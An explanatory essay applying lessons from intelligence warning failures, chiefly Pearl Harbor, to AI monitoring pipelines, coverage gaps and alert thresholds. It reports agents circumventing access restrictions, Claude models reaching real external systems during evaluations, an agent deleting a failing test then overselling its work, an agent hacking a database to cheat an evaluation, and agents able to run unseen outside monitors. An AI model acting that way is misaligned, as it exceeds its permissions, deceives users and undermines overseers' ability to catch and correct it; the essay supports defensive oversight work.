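# Lessons from intelligence warning failures for automated triage in AI monitoring

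## What an AI monitoring pipeline does and how warnings fail

AI monitoring means checking what AI systems do while they are in use, so that people can catch mistakes and unauthorized actions before they cause serious harm. Much of it now concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. An agent working on software may take hundreds of actions with no person watching. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, its actions and their results. The surrounding computer systems also record telemetry, such as logs of network traffic and of the use of passwords and other credentials.

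A large developer accumulates millions of transcripts. Nearly all are harmless, and no developer employs enough people to read more than a small fraction. Developers therefore use a monitor, an automated system that scores transcripts or telemetry for misbehavior and sends a small share to people. The monitor is often an AI model too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one frontier agent now typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security monitoring. How well this can work depends on the monitored system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which overseers can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

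Intelligence services have done a version of this job for much longer. They too collect far more than anyone can read, hoping to find the few items that point to an attack, and they call the task warning. Sometimes they fail and thousands of people die, and commissions and historians then go through the files to find out who had which report and what happened to it. AI monitoring has hardly any literature of that kind yet, but the literature on surprise attack is large, and much of it concerns steps that a monitoring pipeline also has.

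### One run, from log to decision

OpenAI runs such a pipeline over the coding agents its staff use to write and change software, and described it publicly in March 2026. These agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some company systems and can inspect the code and documentation of the safeguards that constrain them. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) recounts one run in which an agent got the error message "Access is denied", tried several ways around the restriction, and eventually switched to an approach that complied with it. The run is a useful example because it ended without disaster and its seriousness is not immediately obvious.

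The first step is collection, which means saving each run's transcript where the monitor can access it. In OpenAI's standard internal deployments, the monitor receives the whole conversation: messages from the user, developer and assistant, the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and every tool call with its output. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic falls outside this coverage, mostly from bespoke or local setups. Even so, 0.1 percent of ten million runs would be ten thousand, and agents in unusual local setups don't obviously behave better than average.

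The monitor, which OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, then scores each run within 30 minutes of its end by assigning a category and a severity level. The transcripts mix signals, which are observations that point to the danger, with noise, which is everything that hides the danger or points elsewhere. Repeated attempts to get past a refusal are a signal. But human programmers often meet that error message and try something else, so many transcripts that contain it show only troubleshooting.

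A run becomes an alert only if its score reaches a threshold that someone has set. Triage then sorts the alerts into those to dismiss, keep for later or pass on. At the review stage, a person or another model opens the alert and works out what happened, for instance whether the user's request had invited the agent to push past the restriction. Escalation means passing an alert to someone with more authority or a wider view, such as a manager who can switch off an agent that another department depends on, or a colleague who has seen five similar alerts that week. OpenAI escalated its moderate-severity alerts to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. People there see only the interactions that look problematic, which OpenAI also presents as a way of protecting its staff's privacy.

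Action is whatever changes as a result of a warning. In the access-denied case, OpenAI concluded that the wording of its developer prompt (the agent's standing instructions) had encouraged the behavior, and rewrote the prompt. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI's response came after the run was over, because a monitor that reads finished runs cannot stop a run in progress. The appendix on internal monitoring in the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists asynchronous monitoring, which happens after the fact, separately from blocking interventions such as sandboxes (closed-off environments for agents) and classifiers that stop an action. OpenAI has said that faster review could eventually allow checks before its agents act.

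Over five months, OpenAI's system went through tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehavior on purpose. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming. The alerts amount to at most one in ten thousand runs, or six or seven a day, which a handful of people can read carefully. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the system flagged the right conversations.

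By the end of October, OpenAI had added more automated steps between the transcript and the person reviewing it. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before human response: activation probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical states instead of its words), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The stages are still recognizable, but models now do a good part of the triage and review as well as the scoring, so a wrong dismissal at those stages is presumably more often a model's mistake than it used to be.

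### The half of the table that nobody sees

On any run, the monitor can flag real misbehavior, miss it, flag a harmless run, or correctly leave a harmless run unflagged. For example, if 10 of 1,000 runs contain real misbehavior, the monitor might flag 8 of those and 20 harmless ones, for 28 flags in total.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes over it |
|---|---|---|
| Run contains misbehavior | Hit (8) | Miss (2) |
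| Run is harmless | False alarm (20) | Correct dismissal (970) |

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs, 10 of which contain misbehavior, and flags 8 of those 10 along with 20 harmless runs. The base rate is the share of all runs that contain misbehavior, here 1 percent. Recall is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 10. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 20 out of 990, or about 2 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, 8 out of 28, which is under a third. Most of the alerts are therefore false, though a reader who confuses precision with the false-positive rate would expect about 98 percent of them to be real. If the recall and false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls further as misbehavior becomes rarer.

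How rare misbehavior is depends on whose runs are monitored and what counts as misbehavior, so a developer cannot simply look up the base rate for its own traffic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI model as a judge to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviors, overselling success and weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat, the judge found severe cases of each in just under 2 percent. In sessions from Zhang's own organization, the AI research group Transluce, the rates were 0.1 percent for overselling and zero for weakened review, out of more than 3,600 sessions in each case. The SWE-chat rate is also at least a hundred times higher than OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts, probably more because the definitions and users differ than because the agents do.

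It also cannot fill in the whole table. Reviewers open alerts, so they eventually tell hits from false alarms, but nobody opens the 972 runs that the monitor passed over, which include two misses and 970 correct dismissals. In March, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. OpenAI could say that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but employees report only what they notice, and misbehavior conspicuous enough for a busy engineer to notice is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. The latest monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI described that test as easier in several respects than real deployment.

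### Warning failures

A warning failure is harm that occurs even though signs of it were available, because people or systems did not collect them, recognize them, pass them on or act on them. If an agent does damage without leaving any sign beforehand, the monitor's miss is a surprise rather than a warning failure, because no pipeline could have warned of it. A warning failure can also happen after the monitor scores a run correctly. For example, the monitor might flag a run, a reviewer might dismiss the agent's behavior as troubleshooting, and the agent might then wipe a customer's database.

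Four surprise attacks provide unusually well-documented examples of how warnings fail. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and historians have argued since the attack over whether officials in Washington already had the decisive signs or never received them.

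On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass near the front lines. Until the last hours, it explained the build-up largely as exercises and defensive precautions.

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA and the FBI each had some information about the plot, including the names of two hijackers, but nobody combined it in time.

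On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities.

These cases correspond roughly to different stages of a pipeline. Pearl Harbor is the case where the debate is about collection. In 1973 the reports came in, but the people reviewing them explained them away. In 2001 separate offices held pieces of information that meant little until someone combined them. In 2023 the attack plan was available in writing but did not change what commanders did. Historians would dispute each of these placements, not least because every attack involved failures at more than one stage.

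AI monitoring already has a small case of warning failure. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which are tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online, and it found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for the independent evaluation group METR, staff came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth incident there. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) points out that this incident dated from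 January. The evidence had therefore been in files that nobody had searched for it for about seven months. Collection had in one sense succeeded, because the transcripts had been kept, but they gave almost no warning while no monitor read them.

### Where the comparison holds

The most obvious similarity between intelligence warning and AI monitoring is that the events they look for are rare. An analyst may spend a career watching a border that no army ever crosses, and OpenAI's monitor went through tens of millions of runs without finding one real case at top severity. Because most alerts turn out to be nothing, reviewers get used to expecting nothing and are nearly always right, and they have few real cases to learn from. Quiet months are also weak evidence that the next one will be quiet. In August 2026, Zhang mentioned in passing that an internal OpenAI agent had hacked the production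 database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Ambiguity is easy to underrate because hindsight removes it. Troops near a border, for example, may be there for an exercise. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the transcripts of a real intrusion and a harmless exercise must have looked much alike, since the instructions in both described a simulation. The difference was whether the network was real, and a monitor can look for evidence of that in telemetry or in details such as a public web address.

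Coding agents produce similar but milder puzzles every day. In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed a failing test, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Zhang reasonably counts this as overselling. A hurried reviewer might just as easily blame a careless summary, and would probably decide based on what they already thought of the agent, much as analysts have tended to interpret troop movements. To capture such doubts, Zhang's judge marks whether a behavior is present and separately records whether the verdict was a "tough call".

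An automated monitor can process every transcript, but the people who review its alerts can read only so many of them well. Someone therefore has to decide what the reviewers will never see, long before anyone knows which items will matter. Intelligence services make that decision with distribution lists and reporting rules, and AI developers make it by setting a threshold for alerts.

### Where it may break down

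AI developers can reread all their old transcripts. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. No intelligence service can search its whole past this way, because its files never contained most of what it would want to look for. However, a search of old transcripts finds harm after it has happened. Finding the four incidents again is also a fairly mild test of the search, because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

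Developers can reread the record of what an agent did, and they can also rerun the situation a thousand times, changing one sentence of the agent's instructions. Israeli analysts could not rerun the weeks before the October 1973 war. The reruns are less informative if an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, which is one reason Zhang gives for studying real sessions. Developers can also read the agent's written reasoning, which gives them a view of its planning that an intelligence service gets only from a broken code or a well-placed spy. That advantage may shrink, because AISI reports from its pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

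AI developers have less time to act on a warning than Israel's leaders had in 1973. Those leaders received their last clear warning before dawn on 6 October and the attack came in the early afternoon, so they had a morning to argue and begin calling up reserves. An agent acts at machine speed, and many agents can act at once. A monitor that reports within half an hour of the end of a run is very quick by the standards of 1973, but too late to prevent any irreversible action the agent took during the run. However, pausing one agent is far less disruptive than mobilizing an army, so a developer can act on weaker evidence than a cabinet would accept, at least until false alarms start to interrupt everyone's work.

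The oddest difference is that the monitor may be the same model as the agent it watches. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to detect misuse by Claude's users. After each response, a short added instruction has Claude assess whether the request was potentially harmful and in what way, how urgently a person should look at the conversation, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and the assessments improve as the models do. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier rather than recall of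 all harmful conversations, so they exclude any harm that both miss.

Self-assessment is less reliable when the question is whether the agent itself misbehaved than when it is whether a user misused it. A model inclined to conceal its conduct is unlikely to report it, and an honest one may repeat its original error. For example, a Claude model that mistook a live network for a simulation might well make the same mistake when reading the transcript afterwards. Intelligence services have seen this kind of shared error among analysts who learned the same assumptions in the same place, checked one another's work and agreed. They have no close counterpart to the concealment problem, short of asking a suspected double agent to assess his own reliability.

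## Choosing what to collect: the dispute over Pearl Harbor

A monitor can score only what somebody has decided to record and send to it. Developers tend to make that decision early, for engineering convenience, and then forget they made it. Historians dispute whether the Americans ever had the decisive signs of the Pearl Harbor attack. Their dispute matters for this decision because a developer with a fixed budget would spend it differently depending on who is right.

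### What Washington could and couldn't read

In the summer of 1940 American codebreakers solved PURPLE, the system that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages. They called the decoded material Magic. The Army and Navy pooled their intercepts, took turns decoding them on alternate days, and delivered the results to the president, the State Department and a few senior officers.

The list was short because a leak would have led Japan to change its codes. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional investigation written by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, describes the extent of the secrecy. General Hayes Kroner, who ran the intelligence branch of the Army's intelligence division, never had permission to read Magic, although one of his subordinates carried it to the authorized readers. The FBI never learned that Tokyo had sent its Washington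 embassy an outline of the espionage information it wanted. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, and Admiral Richmond Turner, his head of war plans, wrongly thought that Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, was receiving Magic, and neither checked in more than six months. The congressional committee could not establish who had read a given message, because nobody had to initial for it.

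Magic also had a more basic limitation, because Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the attack. The Navy was not reading Japan's naval codes, according to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of the record of the Navy's 1945 Hewitt inquiry. Its analysts relied on traffic analysis, working out where ships were from who was transmitting, how often and from what direction. According to *Decoding Pearl Harbor* (2002), the Navy's codebreaking centers in Washington and the Philippines worked on JN-25B, the Japanese fleet's main code, while the center at Pearl Harbor, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, had orders to work on a naval code that the Japanese seldom used. By one estimate, only a third of the roughly 700 people in Navy radio intelligence did any codebreaking or translation. The rest intercepted messages or located transmitters.

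Differences in communications links probably account for part of this imbalance. According to a Naval History and Heritage Command account of the intercept network, five stations with diplomatic targets had radio and landline links to Washington in August 1940, whereas radio traffic with Hawaii went over single Morse channels. Collection was strongest where messages were easy to send to Washington. An AI developer can similarly end up with excellent logs from its standard coding tool and very little from anywhere else.

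Some of the naval traffic was nevertheless in American files. The introduction to Parker's volume in *United States Cryptologic History* describes Japanese navy messages that nobody translated until 1945, and says they contained clear signs that Japan was assembling a massive carrier strike force. Whether this was a failure of collection depends partly on how the term is defined. The Navy had the intercepts, but they were of little use until someone could read them. Similarly, Anthropic had the transcripts containing its fourth intrusion for seven months before the intrusion was noticed.

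### The messages about ships in harbor

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships inside Pearl Harbor, area by area. On 15 November it asked the consulate to send these reports at irregular intervals, but at least twice a week, and to take extra care to keep them secret. American translators did not finish that second message until 3 December. They translated another message, in which Tokyo asked for the first time about certain defenses of the fleet, only after the attack. Washington passed none of this to Kimmel or to General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii.

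The committee accepted that the requests did not amount to a bombing plan, but thought that officers in Washington should have noticed an unusual interest in the fleet's base and told Hawaii. The requests look more damning in hindsight than they did at the time, when Japan was asking about ships in many places. In the first half of November the same translators were also working on messages about ships and aircraft at Manila and Seattle, and Japanese investigators had taken an interest in naval installations at San Diego, Bremerton and Panama.

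Rochefort told the Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry, that the Japanese foreign office had always collected a vast amount of useless information. He put the ship reports among hundreds of messages that were "just trash", and said that any action by Japan's army or navy would have meant far more (testimony reproduced on the naval codebreaking blog Station HYPO, 2018). This was a sensible rule for sorting messages, but it failed at Pearl Harbor. Even with the files open, it is unclear how much the ship reports mattered. Japanese officers told interrogators after the war that they had given little weight to consular reports, and they did not list the berthing plan among the information that the attackers used.

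### A warning that left out Hawaii

Magic did show that Tokyo had told its ambassadors to reach an agreement by 25 November, then extended the deadline to the 29th and added that afterwards things were "automatically going to happen". On 24 November Stark warned his commanders of a possible surprise move in any direction, including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. Three days later he sent a stronger message, which he called a war warning. He predicted an aggressive move within days and listed the likely targets of a Japanese landing as the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, and possibly Borneo.

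*The War Warning of November 27th*, from the Hewitt Inquiry, compiles the drafters' later testimony about why they omitted Hawaii. Stark said he had named the places where his best intelligence suggested the Japanese would attack. His deputy, Admiral Royal Ingersoll, pointed out that the landing craft the Japanese had assembled were usable only in the Far East. Turner said he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii, but not a landing. He also said that the message of the 24th was based on deduction, so it covered any sort of move, whereas by the 27th Washington knew that Japanese forces were heading south.

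That knowledge was correct, and Japan did attack in Southeast Asia. But it gave Hawaii a less useful warning than the vaguer message had, because readers of a list of threatened places will reasonably infer that unlisted places are safer. AI developers run a similar risk when they replace a general instruction to "look for anything concerning" with a precise list of behaviors drawn from recent incidents.

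The message told Kimmel to "execute an appropriate defensive deployment". Turner and Stark expected this to produce scouting at sea, distant air reconnaissance and a high state of readiness. They did not spell this out, because the Navy liked to leave commanders discretion, and they did not ask for a report. Admiral Claude Bloch, who ran the naval district in Hawaii, could not remember coming across the phrase before. Vice Admiral Charles McMorris testified that the fleet's positions changed little, apart from aircraft sent to Midway and Wake islands and the carriers that delivered them. Short prepared against sabotage. He assumed that the Navy was flying distant reconnaissance, and Kimmel assumed that the Army had its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

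Meanwhile Kimmel's analysts had lost track of part of the Japanese fleet. On 1 December its ships changed their radio call signs after only one month instead of the usual six months. On 2 December Kimmel's intelligence officer reported that he had no reliable information on four aircraft carriers, and Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. The estimate was reasonable, since ships in port have little reason to transmit, but the carriers were not transmitting because they were sailing to Hawaii under radio silence.

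He could have learned the difference from patrol aircraft, but he had too few. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* (2016) attributes the shortage largely to the priority that Washington gave the Atlantic. The patrols he did send out were all southwest of Oahu. The Japanese force, approaching from the north, worked this out by listening to their radio signals.

### The last hours

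The hints became more specific in the final days. Between 3 and 6 December, Kimmel learned four times that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and papers. Nearly all the military witnesses later agreed that this meant war was imminent. Kimmel did not think the news vital at the time and did not tell Short. Short later said that nothing else would have affected him more, although there is evidence that his own staff had told him about the destruction.

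On 6 December the FBI gave both services a transcript of a telephone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan. The person in Japan asked about daily flights, searchlights and ships in Pearl Harbor. The two also talked at length about flowers, which the investigators took for a code. When an assistant intelligence officer brought the transcript to Short that evening, Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

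Washington had one more chance the next morning, when Magic showed that Japan's ambassadors were to deliver a final note at exactly 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, ordered a warning to the Pacific outposts as soon as he saw the message. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, but the officer in charge of transmission did not tell Marshall, and the warning arrived after the attack.

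The first physical contact came outside the harbor at about 6:45, when the destroyer *Ward* sank a midget submarine that was trying to follow a supply ship in. Its captain, Lieutenant William Outerbridge, worried that people ashore would think he had depth-charged a whale, as he recalled in the Hewitt Inquiry's *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*. At 6:53 he sent a second message to make clear that he had also fired on the target. There had been many false submarine reports, and the duty officers asked *Ward* several times to confirm this one. Busy telephone lines slowed them further. Kimmel heard at 7:35, 42 minutes after the second message, and was heading for his headquarters when the attack began at 7:55.

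The radar report is better known. Oahu had five mobile radar stations operating that morning, meant to make up for the lack of patrol aircraft. Four shut down at 7:00 as usual. The fifth, at Opana, was still running two minutes later when Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott saw a large formation 137 miles to the north. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, Elliott called the information center at 7:06, the operators lost the aircraft among echoes from the mountains about half an hour later, and the first bombs fell at about 7:50.

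The plotters at the center had left for breakfast. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot whose only training for the job was a walk through the building and one earlier shift. Tyler said he spoke with the operator at about 7:20. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he explained that he had heard a radio station on the air before dawn and concluded that American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. He also knew that the Navy kept its own movements secret. Tyler told the operator not to worry. Nobody at the center had the job of identifying aircraft, so he had no quick way to check.

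The radar data also went unused after the attack. The stations had tracked the Japanese aircraft as they flew back north, which would have shown the Navy where to search for the carriers. Kimmel said he did not receive the information for two days.

### Too much noise or too little information

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, wrote the most influential account of the warning failure at Pearl Harbor. She argued in *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) that evidence of the attack existed, but it was scattered among agencies, slowed by bureaucracy or locked away for security, and mixed with signs pointing to Southeast Asia or Siberia. She also argued that people interpreted what they saw according to what they already expected. In a later paper, excerpted at length on the business blog SKMurphy (2018), she compared the historian to someone who reads the last page of a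 detective story first. Such a reader finds the clues easily because the background confusion is gone.

Kimmel had written in February 1941 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, and the next month two commanders in Hawaii produced a joint estimate that included an air attack without warning. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", which helps explain why these papers made so little difference. Once an attack seems improbable, people don't look hard for evidence of it. Wohlstetter concluded that no source would ever provide certainty and that governments should prepare graded responses to ambiguous warnings in advance.

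In *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*, the codebreaking historian David Kahn (1991) argued that the United States had failed to collect the decisive information, so better analysis of the existing files would not have uncovered the plan. His argument has considerable merit. With all the noise removed, the file on the evening of 6 December would still have contained only evidence that Japan was about to go to war, its diplomats were burning papers, four carriers were missing, and Japan was interested in ship positions, along with a curious telephone call. A careful reader would have put Pearl Harbor on the list of possible targets, perhaps high on it, but it is much harder to see how that reader could have concluded that the attack would come from the north the next morning. As HistoryNet observes, codebreaking is nearly always the best form of intelligence, and this may have been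 part of the problem. Officials who knew so much about what Japan's diplomats were doing could easily have assumed that they understood Japan's intentions as a whole.

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), Ariel Levite tried to test the idea by comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway, where the same two navies met six months later and the Americans were not surprised. Levite argued that the main difference was the information the Americans had. After Pearl Harbor, Rochefort's unit turned to JN-25. By the spring of 1942 it could still read only a small part of the traffic, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), but that was enough to show an operation taking shape in the central Pacific against a place labeled "AF". The codebreakers believed that AF was Midway. To check, the Navy had the base there broadcast an uncoded complaint that its water plant had broken down,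 and the Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, placed his carriers accordingly, and American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

Levite's critics could fairly ask whether information was the only thing that had changed. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts had already argued that surprise comes mainly from leaders' disbelief and much less from a lack of warning (Betts, 1982). In his reply to Levite, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (Betts, 1989), he objected that Midway happened in the middle of a war. An admiral in May 1942 did not have to decide whether Japan would attack at all, or fear that moving his fleet would start the fighting. In November 1941, Washington was worried about starting a war. An earlier dispatch had told Kimmel to avoid provocative steps, and Ingersoll testified that the war warning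 was meant to convey that war was imminent without doing anything to bring it on. Both the quality of the information and the readiness to believe it therefore differed between Pearl Harbor and Midway, and two cases are not enough to separate their effects.

Erik Dahl later took a position between the two. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compared failures with successes and found that success required both precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. The Air University Press review describes the contrast between Pearl Harbor and Midway as his most convincing evidence. His conclusion fits the record better than either pure position, though a good fit is easier to achieve with two necessary conditions than with one.

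On balance, the critics seem right about the weeks before the attack, when the Americans were not reading the traffic that might have revealed the carrier force. Their case is weaker for the morning itself. The radar plot of a large formation heading for Oahu was highly precise tactical intelligence, and Tyler explained it away much as Wohlstetter would predict. The plot came only fifty minutes before the attack, though, which left time to man the guns and get some fighters into the air, but not to prevent the raid.

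The two explanations also overlap more than the debate suggests, because people collect where they expect to find something. A wrong expectation can therefore lead them to miss records before there is any noise to filter. The patrols flew southwest because the nearest Japanese bases were in that direction. Anthropic's first scan for intrusions likewise covered only transcripts where staff thought an intrusion was possible, and it missed the fourth one.

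### What this means for an AI monitoring budget

A developer that takes Wohlstetter's side would put its money into filtering, with a stronger monitor model, better instructions and more skilled reviewers. A developer that agrees with Kahn and Levite would first connect more places to the monitor it already has. Simple arithmetic helps with the choice. Let *c* be the share of all misbehaving runs that occur where a monitor can read them, and let *r* be the monitor's recall on those runs. The pipeline's overall recall is then

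overall recall = *c* × *r*.

If coverage *c* is 70 percent and the monitor's recall *r* is 90 percent, the pipeline catches 63 percent of misbehavior. Raising recall to 95 percent, which may take a great deal of research, increases the total to 66.5 percent. Raising coverage to 90 percent instead increases it to 81 percent. When coverage is 99 percent, however, nearly all the remaining gains come from better filtering.

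*c* refers to coverage of misbehavior, but developers usually know only their coverage of traffic. OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1 percent outside its monitor is about traffic. If 10,000 of ten million runs are uncovered, and one run in 100,000 misbehaves in the standard setup but one in 1,000 does in the unusual setups, about 100 misbehaving runs will be covered and 10 will not. A pipeline that reads 99.9 percent of traffic would then miss 9 percent of the misbehavior even if its monitor made no mistakes. If the rate in the unusual setups were ten times higher still, it would miss half. Nobody has published the real ratio, but people tend to build unusual setups to do things that the standard one doesn't allow.

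Investigators can test this more directly by checking, for each past incident, whether a record existed, whether any monitor read it, and what score it received. A better monitor would not have helped if the record was missing or unread, nor would more coverage have helped if a monitor read the record and scored it as harmless.

### An inventory of where agents run

The easiest improvement is to list every place where the developer's agents run and the monitor that covers each one. The internal coding tool and customer products are obvious entries. People often forget training environments, subagents, scheduled jobs with no user, researchers' own scripts, and contractors' machines. Evaluations also belong on the list, since OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations in which its agents attacked outside systems in 2026. Part of an imaginary developer's list might look like this.

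| Where agents run | Transcripts | Monitor | Telemetry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding tool | All saved | Reads each run within 30 minutes | Network and credential logs | Monitored |
| Hacking evaluations | All saved | None | Network logs | Unknown |
| Subagents | Only the final answer saved | Reads the parent agent's run | Network logs | Partly unknown |
| Researchers' own scripts | Some saved | None | Credential logs | Unknown |

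A list that depends on teams reporting themselves will have gaps in just the places that matter. The developer can check it against the server logs, which don't depend on any team remembering to keep them. Every run uses the servers on which the models operate, so the number of runs in the logs should match the number of transcripts that reach the monitors. Any shortfall is unmonitored activity that somebody needs to find. Someone should also be responsible for the list. Stark and Turner each believed for months that Kimmel was getting Magic, a mistake that one telephone call would have corrected.

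The last column matters most. When Kimmel's analysts lost the carriers, they should have recorded the location as "unknown", but the estimate that reached Kimmel was "probably in home waters". It is easy to make the same mistake with a dashboard, because a source that sends no data produces no alerts, and readers can take a count of zero to mean that nothing is wrong. A report on the ten million runs above should give the number of alerts among the 9.99 million that the monitor read, and state separately that nobody examined the other 10,000. Until a monitor reads those runs, the developer can limit what the agents in them can do, for example by withholding production credentials, or have people read a random sample. Even if a sample of 300 transcripts contains no misbehavior, the true rate could still be about 1 percent.

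Pairing transcripts with telemetry protects against a different gap. In 1941 the Americans could read Japanese diplomatic messages, but they had only call signs and bearings for the fleet. A transcript is like a decoded message because it gives the agent's reasoning and the commands it issued, while telemetry, like traffic analysis, records activity without explaining it. In the evaluations that Anthropic investigated, for instance, a log of connections to public addresses would have contradicted the instructions. Telemetry also continues when a transcript is missing or incomplete. Matching the two requires a shared identifier for each run and synchronized clocks, which are very hard to reconstruct after an incident.

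It is difficult for outsiders to judge how complete coverage is across the industry. The best independent look so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust. That opportunity implies that monitoring and security at these companies still left room for agents to operate unseen. The report doesn't reliably show which company has better coverage, because METR tried not to invite comparisons and each company could redact material or withdraw silently. It also describes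 agents less capable than today's, and METR expected the risk to grow within months.

### What wider coverage costs

The Navy's experience is a caution against collecting more than anyone can process. It had hundreds of people intercepting messages but only three translators at one of its main codebreaking centers. More intercept stations would mostly have lengthened a queue in which an important message already waited eighteen days. For an AI developer, the equivalent of translation is the computing time a monitor uses to read each run, followed by the hours reviewers spend.

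Saving a transcript costs much less than having a strong model read it, so a developer can decide separately what to save and what to monitor closely. It can keep records from everywhere for later searches, run the expensive monitor where agents have the most dangerous permissions, and use a cheap one elsewhere. The developer can also measure how much a source helps a monitor before paying to have it read routinely. In one study that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes, agents attempted a second task alongside an ordinary one, and a monitor had to flag the runs in which this happened. METR measured how much the monitor improved when it saw the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The same method would work for network logs or any other added source.

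Collecting more data intrudes more on privacy. Transcripts contain employees' half-finished work, customers' code and sometimes medical or personal details, and telemetry can show when people are at their desks. Customers may have contracts that forbid a developer to keep such data. Showing people only the alerts, as OpenAI does, reduces the intrusion. Deleting data from harmless runs early also helps, but then it cannot be searched later. The opposite mistake is to restrict access too tightly, as happened with Magic. The committee accepted that wide distribution was dangerous, but thought that officials could have paraphrased messages to protect their source and given them to everyone whose job depended on them. In a monitoring pipeline, that might mean a summary with names and code removed. A log of who opened each item would protect privacy and also show who had seen what, which the committee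 could not establish.

Wider coverage also brings more noise, as Wohlstetter's side of the argument would predict. Suppose a developer whose reviewers handle seven alerts a day connects a new source with a million runs a month, nearly all harmless. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, the source will add about 1,000 false alerts a month, or more than thirty a day. The reviewers might then read everything less carefully and recognize fewer real cases than before. The developer could first monitor the new source for a few weeks without sending its alerts to anyone, see how noisy it is, and then decide how suspicious a run from that source must look before a person sees it.

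## Setting the alert threshold when misbehavior is rare

Lowering a monitor's alert threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags many more harmless runs. When misbehavior is rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts, so how low the threshold can go depends on how many alerts reviewers have time to check, not just on the monitor's accuracy.

### From base rate to precision

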